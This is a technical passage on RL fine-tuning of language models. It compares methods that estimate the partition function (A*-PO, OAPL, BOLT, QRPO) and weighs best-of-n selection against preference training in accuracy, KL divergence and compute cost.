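Several recent methods use the plain Monte Carlo estimate of Z with very few samples. Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, introduce A*-PO, which draws eight responses per training prompt from the reference model and computes

```
V̂(x) = β₁ log[ (1/8) · Σᵢ exp(r(x, yᵢ)/β₁) ]
```

The policy then trains on the pointwise loss, using V̂ in place of β log Z and sampling one new response per prompt at each step. In *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026) adapt the method to stored responses and call this version OAPL. An older copy of the policy generates the responses and serves as the reference model until the next synchronisation.

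| | A*-PO | OAPL |
|---|---|---|
| Samples per estimate | 8 | 8 |
| β₁, used in the estimate | 0.5 | 1 |
| β₂, used in the policy loss | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Training responses | One new response per prompt | The same 8 responses |

V̂ does not estimate the policy loss's normaliser, because β₁ and β₂ differ. If the reference model solves a task half the time, the exact value of β log Z is 0.72 at β = 0.5 and 0.999 at β = 0.001. With V̂ = 0.72 and β₂ = 0.001, the loss would be zero only if every correct response became e²⁸³ times as likely, but their total probability can at most double. Both methods therefore behave more like ordinary reinforcement learning with V̂ as a baseline and a very weak KL penalty. Brantley and colleagues' theoretical guarantee covers the version with a single β.

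Brantley and colleagues tested A*-PO by training Qwen2.5 models on the MATH problems. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 76.2% on MATH500 with A*-PO, compared with 74.6% with REBEL, 74.4% with PPO and 73.2% with GRPO. Training took 11.0 hours with A*-PO, 14.7 with REBEL, 20.5 with PPO and 20.2 with GRPO. At 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, A*-PO's accuracy was close to that of the other methods. GRPO used only two responses per prompt, which makes its group average noisy.

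The quality of the estimate still mattered. When Brantley and colleagues increased the number of samples from 1 to 32 for the 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy on MATH500 rose until about eight samples and then levelled off. Results also improved as they lowered β₁ from infinity, where V̂ is the average reward, towards 1/8. As β₁ approaches 0, V̂ approaches the highest reward among the eight samples, which the policy may be unable to reach regularly.

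The same eight samples identify prompts that the reference model rarely solves. Dropping the prompts where all eight failed shortened training by 28% and slightly raised accuracy. OAPL's programming experiments also left out prompts without a correct response, which are the cases where the estimate of Z is least informative.

Ritter and colleagues synchronised the two copies every 50 updates on mathematics, and OAPL did better than GRPO on three sets of competition problems. In programming, OAPL matched DeepCoder, an open model trained with a variant of GRPO, using about 200,000 generated responses instead of 650,000. The researchers chose the best of four checkpoints by score on the test benchmark, which favours OAPL.

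Ritter and colleagues note that REBEL and the training of Kimi K2, a 2025 model from Moonshot AI, use baselines computed from a group of responses instead of estimating Z.

### Estimates used as training weights

BOLT, a method that Shu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR*, propose, uses the estimate of Z as a scaling factor. BOLT draws responses from the reference model, scores them once, and trains the policy to imitate them with the loss

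```
−[exp(r(x, y)/β) / Ẑ(x)] · log π(y|x)
```

An error in Ẑ(x) multiplies the weights of all responses to that prompt by the same factor. Their relative weights stay correct, so the policy's target for the prompt is unchanged, but the prompt counts for more or less in the total loss. Leaving out Ẑ would weight each prompt by Z(x). For tasks with success rates of 50% and 1% at β = 0.1, the easier task would then count 50 times as much as the harder one.

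A correct scale doesn't make up for missing responses. Shu and colleagues prove that a policy restricted to the stored responses falls short of the best objective value by at least β log(1/q), where q is the total probability that the target policy gives those responses. If 50 attempts at the 1% task all fail, q is at most 0.45% and the shortfall is at least 0.54, which is the entire possible improvement. More passes over the same data cannot remove this shortfall, although a trained network may generalise to responses outside the set.

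The size of Z matters more when two reference models compete. Lin, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Think*, apply BOLT to a vision-language model that can answer directly or reason at length first. One reference model supplies the direct answers and another the reasoned ones. If the two have equal prior weight, the target's share of direct answers is

```
Z_direct / (Z_direct + Z_reasoned)
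```

With normalisers of 2 and 6, the share is 25%. Overestimating Z_direct raises the share, so this error does change the target. On 100 prompts, the predicted shares correlated at 0.94 with the trained model's behaviour. This correlation shows that training reproduced the estimated shares, but it does not test the estimates against the true normalisers.

### Why a rough estimate can be enough

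A moderate β makes eight samples far more informative. On a task with a 1% success rate, all eight responses fail 92% of the time, which gives an estimate of 0 for β log Z at any β. The true value depends heavily on β:

| β | True β log Z | Estimate after eight failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.54 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.995 | 0 |

At β = 0.5, the estimate is nearly right even though no sampled response succeeds. At β = 0.001, it is wrong by almost the full range of the reward, which explains why A*-PO and OAPL use a larger β for the estimate.

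Training also averages over many prompts. With a 50% success rate, β = 0.5 and eight samples, the standard error of Ẑ is 27% of Z, or about 0.13 in β log Z. These random errors largely cancel across thousands of prompts. The downward bias from taking the logarithm doesn't cancel, but here it is only about 0.02. Estimating the probability of a particular response involves no such averaging, so a 27% error in Z would carry over directly to that probability.

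An error shared by all responses to a prompt doesn't change the average update when the responses are fresh samples from the policy. This holds for A*-PO at the start of each update. It holds only approximately for OAPL, because the eight responses used for the estimate are also the training data, and because the policy moves away from the copy that generated them.

Repeated rounds of training can move a model far from the original while keeping β moderate. Matrenok and colleagues show that N exact rounds at a given β, each using the previous round's result as its reference model, lead to the same policy as a single round at β/N. With the normally distributed rewards used earlier, estimating Z to within 10% in each of ten rounds at β = 1 takes 1,720 samples per prompt in total, while one round at β = 0.1 needs 2.7 × 10⁴⁵. Each round samples from a better model, so high rewards become common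 enough to measure. Real training only approximates each intermediate target, and its errors carry over into the next round.

### Computing Z from reward quantiles

Quantile reward policy optimisation (QRPO), the method of Matrenok and colleagues, replaces each reward with its quantile F(y) among the reference model's responses. For continuous rewards, these quantiles are uniform between 0 and 1, so

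```
Z = ∫₀¹ exp(u/β) du = β(e^(1/β) − 1)
```

At β = 0.1, Z is about 2,203 and β log Z is 0.77. The policy can then train on single responses with the pointwise loss:

```
[ F(y) − 0.77 − 0.1 · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) ]²
```

A response at the 90th percentile should become 3.7 times as likely, and the median response about one fifteenth as likely. Only responses above the 77th percentile gain probability. This threshold rises to about the 95th percentile at β = 0.01 and the 99th at β = 0.001.

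Using the exact Z removes one source of noise, but QRPO must estimate the quantile. It draws n responses from the reference model and finds the fraction that score no higher than the training response. The standard error is √(F(1−F)/n), where F is the true quantile. For a median response, this is 0.16 with 10 samples and 0.11 with 20. At β = 0.1, an error of 0.11 changes the desired log-probability by 1.1 nats, which is a factor of three in probability. This is substantial, but far smaller than the 24 nats by which a thousand-sample estimate of log Z fell short in the earlier example with normally distributed rewards.

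Errors in an estimated quantile also average out better than errors in an estimated log Z. A model trained with squared error learns the average of noisy values, and the estimated quantile is correct on average. The logarithm of an estimated Z is biased low, and averaging would preserve that bias.

Matrenok and colleagues used between 1 and 20 reference responses per prompt. Using more steadily improved the results when the training responses came from the reference model. When the training responses came from a stronger model, one to three reference responses were nearly enough, because most of the training responses scored near the top of the reference distribution.

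Their experiments compared QRPO with DPO, REBEL and SimPO, a variant of DPO that drops the reference model and divides log-probabilities by length. They trained 225 models to tune each method. The first four rows below show length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark with a language model as judge. The last row shows the average share of tests passed on LeetCode programming problems.

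| Starting model and data | Before training | DPO | SimPO | REBEL | QRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | 18.1% | 47.7% | 49.2% | 46.3% | 50.6% |
| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | 18.1% | 39.4% | 47.0% | 39.5% | 49.8% |
| Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | 27.6% | 42.1% | 44.0% | 40.7% | 44.4% |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 27.2% | 38.8% | 38.8% | 31.5% | 38.8% |
| Llama 8B, LeetCode | 20.9% | 30.2% | 22.3% | 26.1% | 32.7% |

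QRPO led clearly with Llama but only matched the best alternatives with Mistral. On LeetCode, it beat DPO by 2.5 points, with margins of 1.0 for QRPO and 1.4 for DPO. This fits the case for absolute rewards, since turning test results into preferences discards how many tests each program passed. But REBEL, which keeps the size of the difference, did worse than DPO on LeetCode, so the amount of reward information doesn't fully explain the ranking.

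Using scores directly also reduced the bias towards long responses. The reward model in these tests corrects for a preference for long answers, but DPO and SimPO, which used its scores only to label pairs, still favoured longer responses. QRPO and REBEL showed much less of this bias.

The best chat results came from very small values of β, and one of the strongest used 0.0003. At such values, nearly all training responses lose probability, and improvement depends on the network generalising towards better responses that it has not seen. Matrenok and colleagues observed quick gains followed by sharp declines when β was this small. They recommend repeated rounds at a larger β for models that must perform many tasks.

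### The price of changing the reward

QRPO's normaliser is exact, but for a different target from the one the original rewards define. The new target depends only on a reward's rank, not its size, as in best-of-n. Gui and colleagues identified this target as the policy with the highest win rate for its KL divergence, with their constant c equal to 1/β. It resembles best-of-n with n = 1/β + 1. At β = 0.1, it makes the highest-scoring response 10 times as likely, compared with 11 times under best-of-11.

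A further function f can reshape the quantiles, and a one-dimensional integral then gives the normaliser:

```
Z = ∫₀¹ exp(f(u)/β) du
```

Applying the inverse of the normal distribution function to the quantiles gives normally distributed rewards, with Z = exp(1/(2β²)). The reward distribution is still the same for every prompt, whatever the original rewards were. But the tail becomes difficult again, because a response that beats all 20 reference samples has an estimated quantile of 1, which this function maps to infinity.

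Rewards with only a few possible values break the formula. On a pass-or-fail task with a success rate p, every success has quantile 1 and every failure has quantile 1 − p, so

```
Z = (1 − p) · exp((1 − p)/β) + p · exp(1/β)
```

At p = 50% and β = 0.1, the normaliser is about 11,087, five times its value for continuous rewards. At p = 1%, failures have a quantile of 0.99, almost as high as that of successes. The quantile target therefore raises the success rate only from 1% to 1.1%, whereas the target for the original reward raises it to 99.6%.

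For rewards with fewer than about ten possible values, Matrenok and colleagues recommend estimating the probability of each value by counting, then using these estimates in the sum for Z. The normaliser then varies between prompts again and depends on a finite sample. They treat LeetCode's pass rates as continuous, which is an approximation when many programs score zero or full marks.

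## Selection at inference time compared with preference training

Best-of-n does not change the reference model, so it must search for a good response from scratch for every prompt. Preference training changes the sampling distribution to make good responses more likely. The next round of sampling then produces them more often, along with better ones that were too rare to appear before.

### Ten small steps instead of one large one

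As Matrenok and colleagues showed, ten exact rounds of training at β = 1, each with the previous round's result as its reference model, lead to the same policy as one round at β = 0.1. Each round multiplies the probability of a response by exp(r) and renormalises, so the final model is

```
π₁₀(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(10 · r(x, y)) / (Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Z₁₀)
```

Here Z_k is the average of exp(r) over responses from the model that round k starts with. The large normaliser splits into ten small factors, and the developer can estimate each one by sampling from that round's starting model.

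For normally distributed rewards, Faria and Smith derive that this reweighting shifts the mean and leaves the standard deviation unchanged. With a standard deviation of 1 and β = 1, each round raises the mean by 1. The tenth round starts from a mean of 9, and its factor is as easy to estimate as the first. The earlier total of 1,720 samples gives each factor a 10% error, but the relative variances of independent factors roughly add, so their product has an error of about 32%. Reducing the product's error to 10% takes about 1,720 samples per round, or about 17,000 in all, compared with 2.7 × 10⁴⁵ for one round at β = 0.1. Best-of-n would need roughly 10²³ samples for every prompt to reach the same average reward of 10.

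Selecting in ten stages without training does not give this saving. In the task with a 1% success rate and a reward of 1 or 0, each round at β = 1 multiplies the odds of success by e.

| Round | Success rate at the start | Average trials for one exact draw from the round's target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2.7 |
| 2 | 2.7% | 2.6 |
| 4 | 17% | 2.1 |
| 6 | 60% | 1.3 |
| 10 | 98.8% | 1.0 |

Rejection sampling needs 2.7 draws from the reference model for one draw from the first target. A draw from the second target needs 2.6 draws from the first, each of which needs 2.7 draws from the reference model. Over ten rounds these numbers multiply to 100, exactly the number of draws needed for one round at β = 0.1. A trained model stores the earlier rounds in its parameters, so the numbers add instead, and one draw in each of the ten rounds takes 17 trials in total. Training needs many draws per round,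 but only once.

### When the rounds are imperfect

All of this assumes that each round fits its target. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards*, study what happens when it doesn't. For rewards between 0 and 1, they compare best-of-K from the initial model with a single response from one of the T trained models, picked at random. Best-of-K leads by at most

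```
β · log K / T + constant · √(β · L)
```

where L is the average training loss, which is zero when every round fits exactly. For K = 16 and β = 1, the first term is 0.28 after ten rounds and 0.028 after a hundred. More rounds do nothing to shrink the second term.

Zhang and Zhang also bound the reward of the final model when rewards are 0 or 1. The contribution of a given fitting error to this bound grows with the square of the number of rounds, so if the rounds double, errors must be a quarter as large to keep the same guarantee. The theorem requires a β roughly proportional to the maximum response length, which is far from the 0.01 used in their experiments.

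Those experiments trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, on mathematics for 8,000 updates. The model averaged 46.58% on five benchmarks when the reference model was replaced every 160 updates, and 32.96% when it stayed fixed. The formula for combining rounds can't explain the difference. At β = 0.01, even one exact round multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e¹⁰⁰, so the fixed target already puts nearly all its probability on correct answers wherever the reference model has any realistic chance of producing one. The gain presumably comes from how training approaches the target.

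*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports a similar result. Resetting the reference model k times gave about the same reward-model score as lowering β to β/k, as the formula predicts, but a significantly higher true reward. Two procedures with the same optimum can therefore produce different models, since neither reaches it.

Repeated rounds also weaken the KL penalty's protection. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) distinguishes a fixed reference model from one that is updated every round. The fixed model keeps the policy near its starting point, while the updated one limits each step but not the total distance moved. In the normal example, each model is 0.5 nats from the one before it, but the tenth is 50 nats from the original, and at that distance the reward model's scores may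 no longer be reliable.

Training also needs some success to start from. An exact round can't raise a probability of zero, and a small batch of attempts at a hard task may contain no success to learn from. Shu and colleagues calculate the effective sample size when all training uses one batch from the reference model. If that model succeeds with probability p and the target is almost always correct, the effective sample size is about p times the number of samples. A thousand samples at p = 1% are then equivalent to about ten, so they recommend fresh samples from the current model when successes are rare but not absent. The loss is much smaller at β = 1 with rewards of 0 or 1, where a thousand samples are always equivalent to at least 786.

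### How many prompts repay the training

Preference training uses extra compute once, whereas best-of-n uses it on every prompt. In this comparison, the generator and reward model each have 8 billion parameters, and each response is 500 tokens long. A developer makes 60,000 preference pairs by sampling two responses to each prompt and marking the one with the higher reward as preferred, then trains on the pairs for one pass with DPO. Generating a response, scoring it or computing its probability takes about 8 × 10¹² operations. Training on a response takes about three times as many, because computing gradients takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass.

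| Step, for 120,000 responses | Operations |
|---|---|
| Generate the responses | 0.96 × 10¹⁸ |
| Score them | 0.96 × 10¹⁸ |
| Compute their reference-model probabilities | 0.96 × 10¹⁸ |
| Train the policy | 2.88 × 10¹⁸ |
| Total | 5.76 × 10¹⁸ |

Preference training takes 16 hours on one processor that sustains 10¹⁴ operations per second. Best-of-16 takes 2.56 × 10¹⁴ operations per prompt. The trained model still has to generate one response, so best-of-16 uses 2.48 × 10¹⁴ more operations per prompt than the trained model does. Dividing the training compute by this difference gives a break-even point of about 23,000 prompts, after which best-of-16 has used more compute in total. A service with a million prompts a day reaches that number in 33 minutes. The break-even point is about 103,000 prompts for best-of-4 and 5,700 for best-of-64.

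The calculation assumes that one response from the trained model is as good as the best of 16 from the reference model, but it may be better or worse. If the trained model needed best-of-4 to match that quality, the break-even point would rise to 30,000 prompts. Tuning has a larger effect, since ten training runs on the same pairs raise the total to 3.2 × 10¹⁹ operations and the break-even point to about 128,000 prompts.

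Prompt tokens add compute to both methods. With prompts of 2,000 tokens, which the reward model rereads for every response, the two methods use the same total compute at about 35,000 prompts. The operation count also doesn't measure waiting time. Best-of-16 shows no text until the reward model has scored all the finished responses, while a trained model can show its first words immediately.

Reinforcement learning usually takes more compute than one pass of DPO. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) measured the trade-off between reinforcement learning and best-of-n for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a text-to-image model. Generating one image took 1.75 seconds and best-of-16 took 28.7 seconds, so 1,000 processor-hours of training save as much compute as they use after about 134,000 prompts. The developers of the trained version estimate that their run took about 2,000 hours, which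 raises the threshold to 267,000 prompts. A newer training method that needs only about 90 hours on faster processors would lower it to about 36,000.

### Comparisons at equal KL divergence

The first systematic comparisons of the two approaches measured how much reward each gained for a given distance from the reference model. In their 2022 study of over-optimisation, Gao and colleagues found that policies trained with PPO moved much further in KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar gain in reward. Best-of-n changes a response's probability only through its score, so two responses with nearly equal scores keep roughly the same relative odds. Training can also change the length, phrasing or randomness of responses, which adds to the KL divergence even if it doesn't raise the reward.

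Later training methods have narrowed this gap. In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025) replaced each reward with its quantile among the reference model's responses before running PPO. The resulting trade-off between win rate and KL divergence was similar to GRPO's and came closer to best-of-n's.

Comparing methods at equal KL is a poor way to choose between them, though, because it leaves out compute. Gui and colleagues concede that comparing best-of-n with a trained model is not entirely fair when best-of-n draws n samples and the trained model draws one. Best-of-n also stays within 6 nats of the reference model even at n = 1,000, so the two can't be compared at larger distances.

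### Comparisons at equal compute

Faria and Smith ran QAlign, their Markov chain method, on the version of Tülu 3 from before preference training. They compared it with a majority vote over answers from the DPO-trained version. QAlign's reward model was trained on the same preference data used for DPO. Each method produced 1,024 responses per question.

| Benchmark | Best-of-n, untrained model | QAlign, untrained model | Majority vote, DPO model |
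|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 31.6% | 58.0% | 55.8% |
| GSM8K | 74.3% | 87.8% | 87.9% |
| TruthfulQA | 45.3% | 51.5% | 45.4% |
| MMLU-Redux | 57.1% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| IFEval | 59.3% | 75.4% | 76.2% |
| Average | 53.5% | 67.1% | 65.6% |

QAlign has the higher average, but the DPO model is slightly ahead on three of the five tests. Without TruthfulQA, QAlign's average lead shrinks from 1.5 points to 0.3. Best-of-n does far worse than either, though choosing among 1,024 candidates with an imperfect reward model is a severe test of the method.

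The budgets are also roughly equal in operations, because the operations QAlign saves on generation offset those its reward model uses. For 500-token responses, each method uses about 8 × 10¹⁵ operations per question. This leaves out DPO training, which Faria and Smith put at 1.75 × 10¹⁹ operations for 271,000 pairs, but that is only as many as either method uses to answer about 2,100 questions at this budget. A more practical difference is that a user of the DPO model can generate a single response with a thousandth of the compute, whereas QAlign without its chain is just the model without preference training.

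A September 2026 comparison, *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang), uses a judge that compares pairs of responses and assigns no scores. The judge's preferences can be circular, with A usually beating B, B beating C and C beating A, in which case no reward can represent them. The paper treats selection as a game between two players who each choose among the same N responses. Its method, Best-of-Nash, picks a response at random, with probabilities set so that no opposing choice wins more than half the time according to the preference model. In the circular example with equal margins, it picks each response a third of the time.

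Best-of-Nash at N = 64 raised the win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model against reference answers from 62.9% with one response to 73.5%, on 100 prompts from a summarisation dataset. Hosseini and colleagues describe this as matching a DPO-trained version of the model. A language model judged each pair in both orders. With 100 prompts the standard error is up to about four points, so a real difference of several points could go unnoticed. The method also takes a lot of compute, since 64 responses make 2,016 pairs. If the preference model is as large as the generator and processes both responses each time, the comparisons take 63 times as many operations as generating the responses. A preference model with one twentieth of the parameters gave similar win rates, which would remove most of that computation.

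### What sampling could not find

Bhatnagar's image study, from November 2026, has the most careful design of these comparisons, although its results may not carry over to text. It compared the base model with a version trained by reinforcement learning. The 398 test prompts were new to the trained model. The training reward came from an object detector that checks images for the requested objects, colours and positions. With one image per prompt, the trained model was correct on 68.0% of prompts and the base model on 41.2%, where an image counted as correct only if two automatic judges both approved it.

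With perfect selection, the base model needed 7.5 images per prompt to match one image from the trained model. When a vision-language model selected the image instead, by answering one yes-or-no question about each, best-of-16 reached 58.8% and best-of-32 only 60.3%. At least one of the 16 images was correct for 75.6% of prompts, so much of the shortfall came from selection.

The choice of judge changed the result. On the same images, best-of-16 scored 10.8 points below the trained model when the judge was a detector similar to the training reward, but 0.5 points above it when the judge was a vision-language model similar to the selector. People who did not know which model had made each image found a gap of 5.5 points (95% interval 0.8 to 10.3), and a repeat with new images found a gap of 6.5 points. Each automatic judge gave the higher score to the method that had optimised for a signal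 similar to that judge. Language model comparisons often use a judge related to the reward model, so they could have the same problem.

Almost all of the gap came from the 79 prompts that asked for one object in a given position relative to another. On these prompts, people judged best-of-16 to be about 37 points behind the trained model. On the other 319, it was 2 points ahead, well within the margin of error. Even a person looking through eight base-model images for each position prompt found a correct one for only 52% of the prompts, while a single image from the trained model was correct for 92%.

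Within 128 attempts per hard prompt, the trained model solved 20 prompts that the base model did not, and the base model solved 3 that the trained model did not. With 1,024 attempts per prompt, the base model solved 10 of those 20. Training had mostly made rare successes common, but on some prompts, drawing about a thousand samples from the base model did not achieve what training did.

With a reward of 1 or 0, the formula for the exact target multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every prompt. The trained model raised the odds sixfold on average, but the factor varied widely between prompts, and 69% of this variation could not be explained by sampling noise. The gains were larger where the base model was weaker. We would expect this if the network applies what it learns on some prompts to others. Selection cannot, because it works on one prompt at a time.

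### Training a model to imitate best-of-n

Training can also target the best-of-n distribution directly, so that a single response is as good as the best of n. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) gives the n-fold inference compute of best-of-n as the reason for this work. The simplest version fine-tunes the model on the best of n responses to each prompt and discards the other n − 1.

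Variational best-of-n relies on the earlier result that best-of-n is the optimum of KL-penalised training when the reward is log F, the logarithm of the reward quantile, and β = 1/(n − 1). This reward varies much more among bad responses than among good ones. Moving from the 50th percentile to the 90th raises it by 0.59, while falling from the 50th to the 1st lowers it by 3.9. A response that scores below every reference sample has an estimated quantile of 0 and a reward of minus infinity, so a practical version needs a lower limit.

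BoNBoN, the method of Gui and colleagues, trains on both the best and the worst of the n responses. As *Reward-Free Code Alignment from Pretrained or Fine-Tuned LLM* (2026) describes it, BoNBoN combines fine-tuning on the best response with IPO, a preference loss that pushes the difference between two log-ratios towards a fixed value. The formula for best-of-n supplies that value. The log-ratio log(π_n/π_ref) differs between the best and worst responses by an average of

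```
(n − 1) · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1))
```

which is about 18.1 nats for n = 8. The developer therefore has no β to tune for this part of the loss.

*Faster WIND* (2024) describes BOND as a method that fine-tunes a model towards best-of-n and can update the reference model as a moving average of the policy. Repeated rounds compound, because the best of two responses that are each the best of two is the best of four. Ten exact rounds of imitating best-of-2 would give a model whose single response matches best-of-1,024, with at most two samples per training example in each round.

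A model that copies best-of-8 exactly keeps the entire gain, since a single response from it beats the reference model 88.9% of the time, 38.9 points above an even chance. If the copy is imperfect, Pinsker's inequality limits the loss in win rate to √(KL/2), where KL is the copy's divergence from best-of-8. A copy within 0.02 nats loses at most 10 points and so keeps at least 74% of the gain. At 0.3 nats, the inequality guarantees almost no gain.

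In tests on dialogue with n = 8, Gui and colleagues found that their model imitated best-of-n well. Its win rate was much higher than that of other trained models with equally small changes in response length. Methods that imitate best-of-n also reproduce the reward model's errors, because those errors affect which responses best-of-n selects.

### Training for a known selection step

If best-of-n will be applied after training, the best policy to train is different from the one that is best with a single response. Suppose one policy always gives a response at the 80th percentile of the reference model's rewards, and a second gives a response at the 99th or the 30th percentile with equal chance. With one response each, the first policy beats the reference model 80% of the time and the second 64.5%. With best-of-4 on both sides, the first wins only 41% of the time, because at least one of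 the reference model's four responses usually beats the 80th percentile. The second wins 90% of the time, because a bad response does no harm if another of the four is good.

Balashankar and colleagues maximise this kind of win rate, in which both the policy and the reference model use best-of-N, minus the usual KL penalty. They prove that the solution is the ordinary target distribution for a transformed reward. For best-of-N, the new reward of a response at quantile u is

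```
Φ(u) = −N² · ∫ᵤ¹ G(v)^(N−1) · v^(N−1) dv
```

where G(v) is the probability that the trained policy's response falls at or below quantile v. Φ(u) measures how the final win rate changes when the policy gives slightly more probability to responses at u. It depends on the policy, which in turn depends on Φ, so Balashankar and colleagues solve the two together by iteration. They found that exp(10u) works almost as well for N = 4. This function barely distinguishes mediocre responses from bad ones and rewards the very best heavily.

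In practice, the method estimates the quantile from 100 reference responses per training prompt, then trains with PPO. With 95% probability, the estimates for all responses are within 0.14 of their true values. On a small version of PaLM 2, the method's best-of-4 win rates were up to 3% higher than the best alternative's for helpfulness and up to 8% higher for summarisation. The alternatives included BOND and BoNBoN. A larger reward model judged the responses and agreed with human labels about 77% of the time. The transformations for N = 2 and N = 4 both beat the other methods at N = 32, so training for the wrong N did little harm.

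The same approach applies to an attacker who asks a question N times and keeps the most harmful answer. A transformation that penalises low quantiles raised the win rate in this worst-of-N setting by up to 5%.

Other methods build the selection step into the training reward. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) compares several, including one that samples k responses and rewards only the best. A variant subtracts the second-highest score from that reward, so the best response is rewarded only for how much it raised the maximum. If three responses score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, the first gets a reward of 0.2 and the others get 0.

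### When each approach is practical

Selection is easier to change. An operator can replace the reward model between prompts, or use a different one for each customer, while a preference-trained model needs another training run. In the earlier example, a run uses as much compute as 23,000 prompts with best-of-16, so a service that revises its reward every week and handles 3,000 prompts a day would use less compute with selection. If the reward model turns out to have a flaw, the operator can reduce n immediately, but a preference-trained model that has learned to exploit the flaw keeps doing so until someone retrains it.

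Hosseini and colleagues point out that many leading models are available only through paid interfaces. Selection may be the only option for these models, and the user then pays for all n responses.

Training has the advantage over selection when query volume is high, when people are waiting for the first words of a response, or when good responses are too rare to find in a sample of practical size. Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge that selection cannot recover responses that the reference model gives negligible probability, and that fine-tuning is still necessary in such cases. Fine-tuning succeeds there only if the model has something to learn from, such as easier prompts, partial rewards or examples from a stronger model.

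A trained model's responses are less diverse than the base model's, so its advantage tends to shrink as the user draws more of them. In Bhatnagar's study, the trained model's lead with perfect selection fell from 26.8 points with one image to 11.8 with 32, though the base model did not overtake it. Bhatnagar cites language model research in which the base model does catch up after many attempts.

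The two approaches also work together. Best-of-16 with the practical selector raised Bhatnagar's trained model from 68.0% to 77.8%, compared with 58.8% for the base model with the same selector. A developer who starts with best-of-n while the reward is still changing loses little by training later, because the selected and rejected responses can become the preference pairs.
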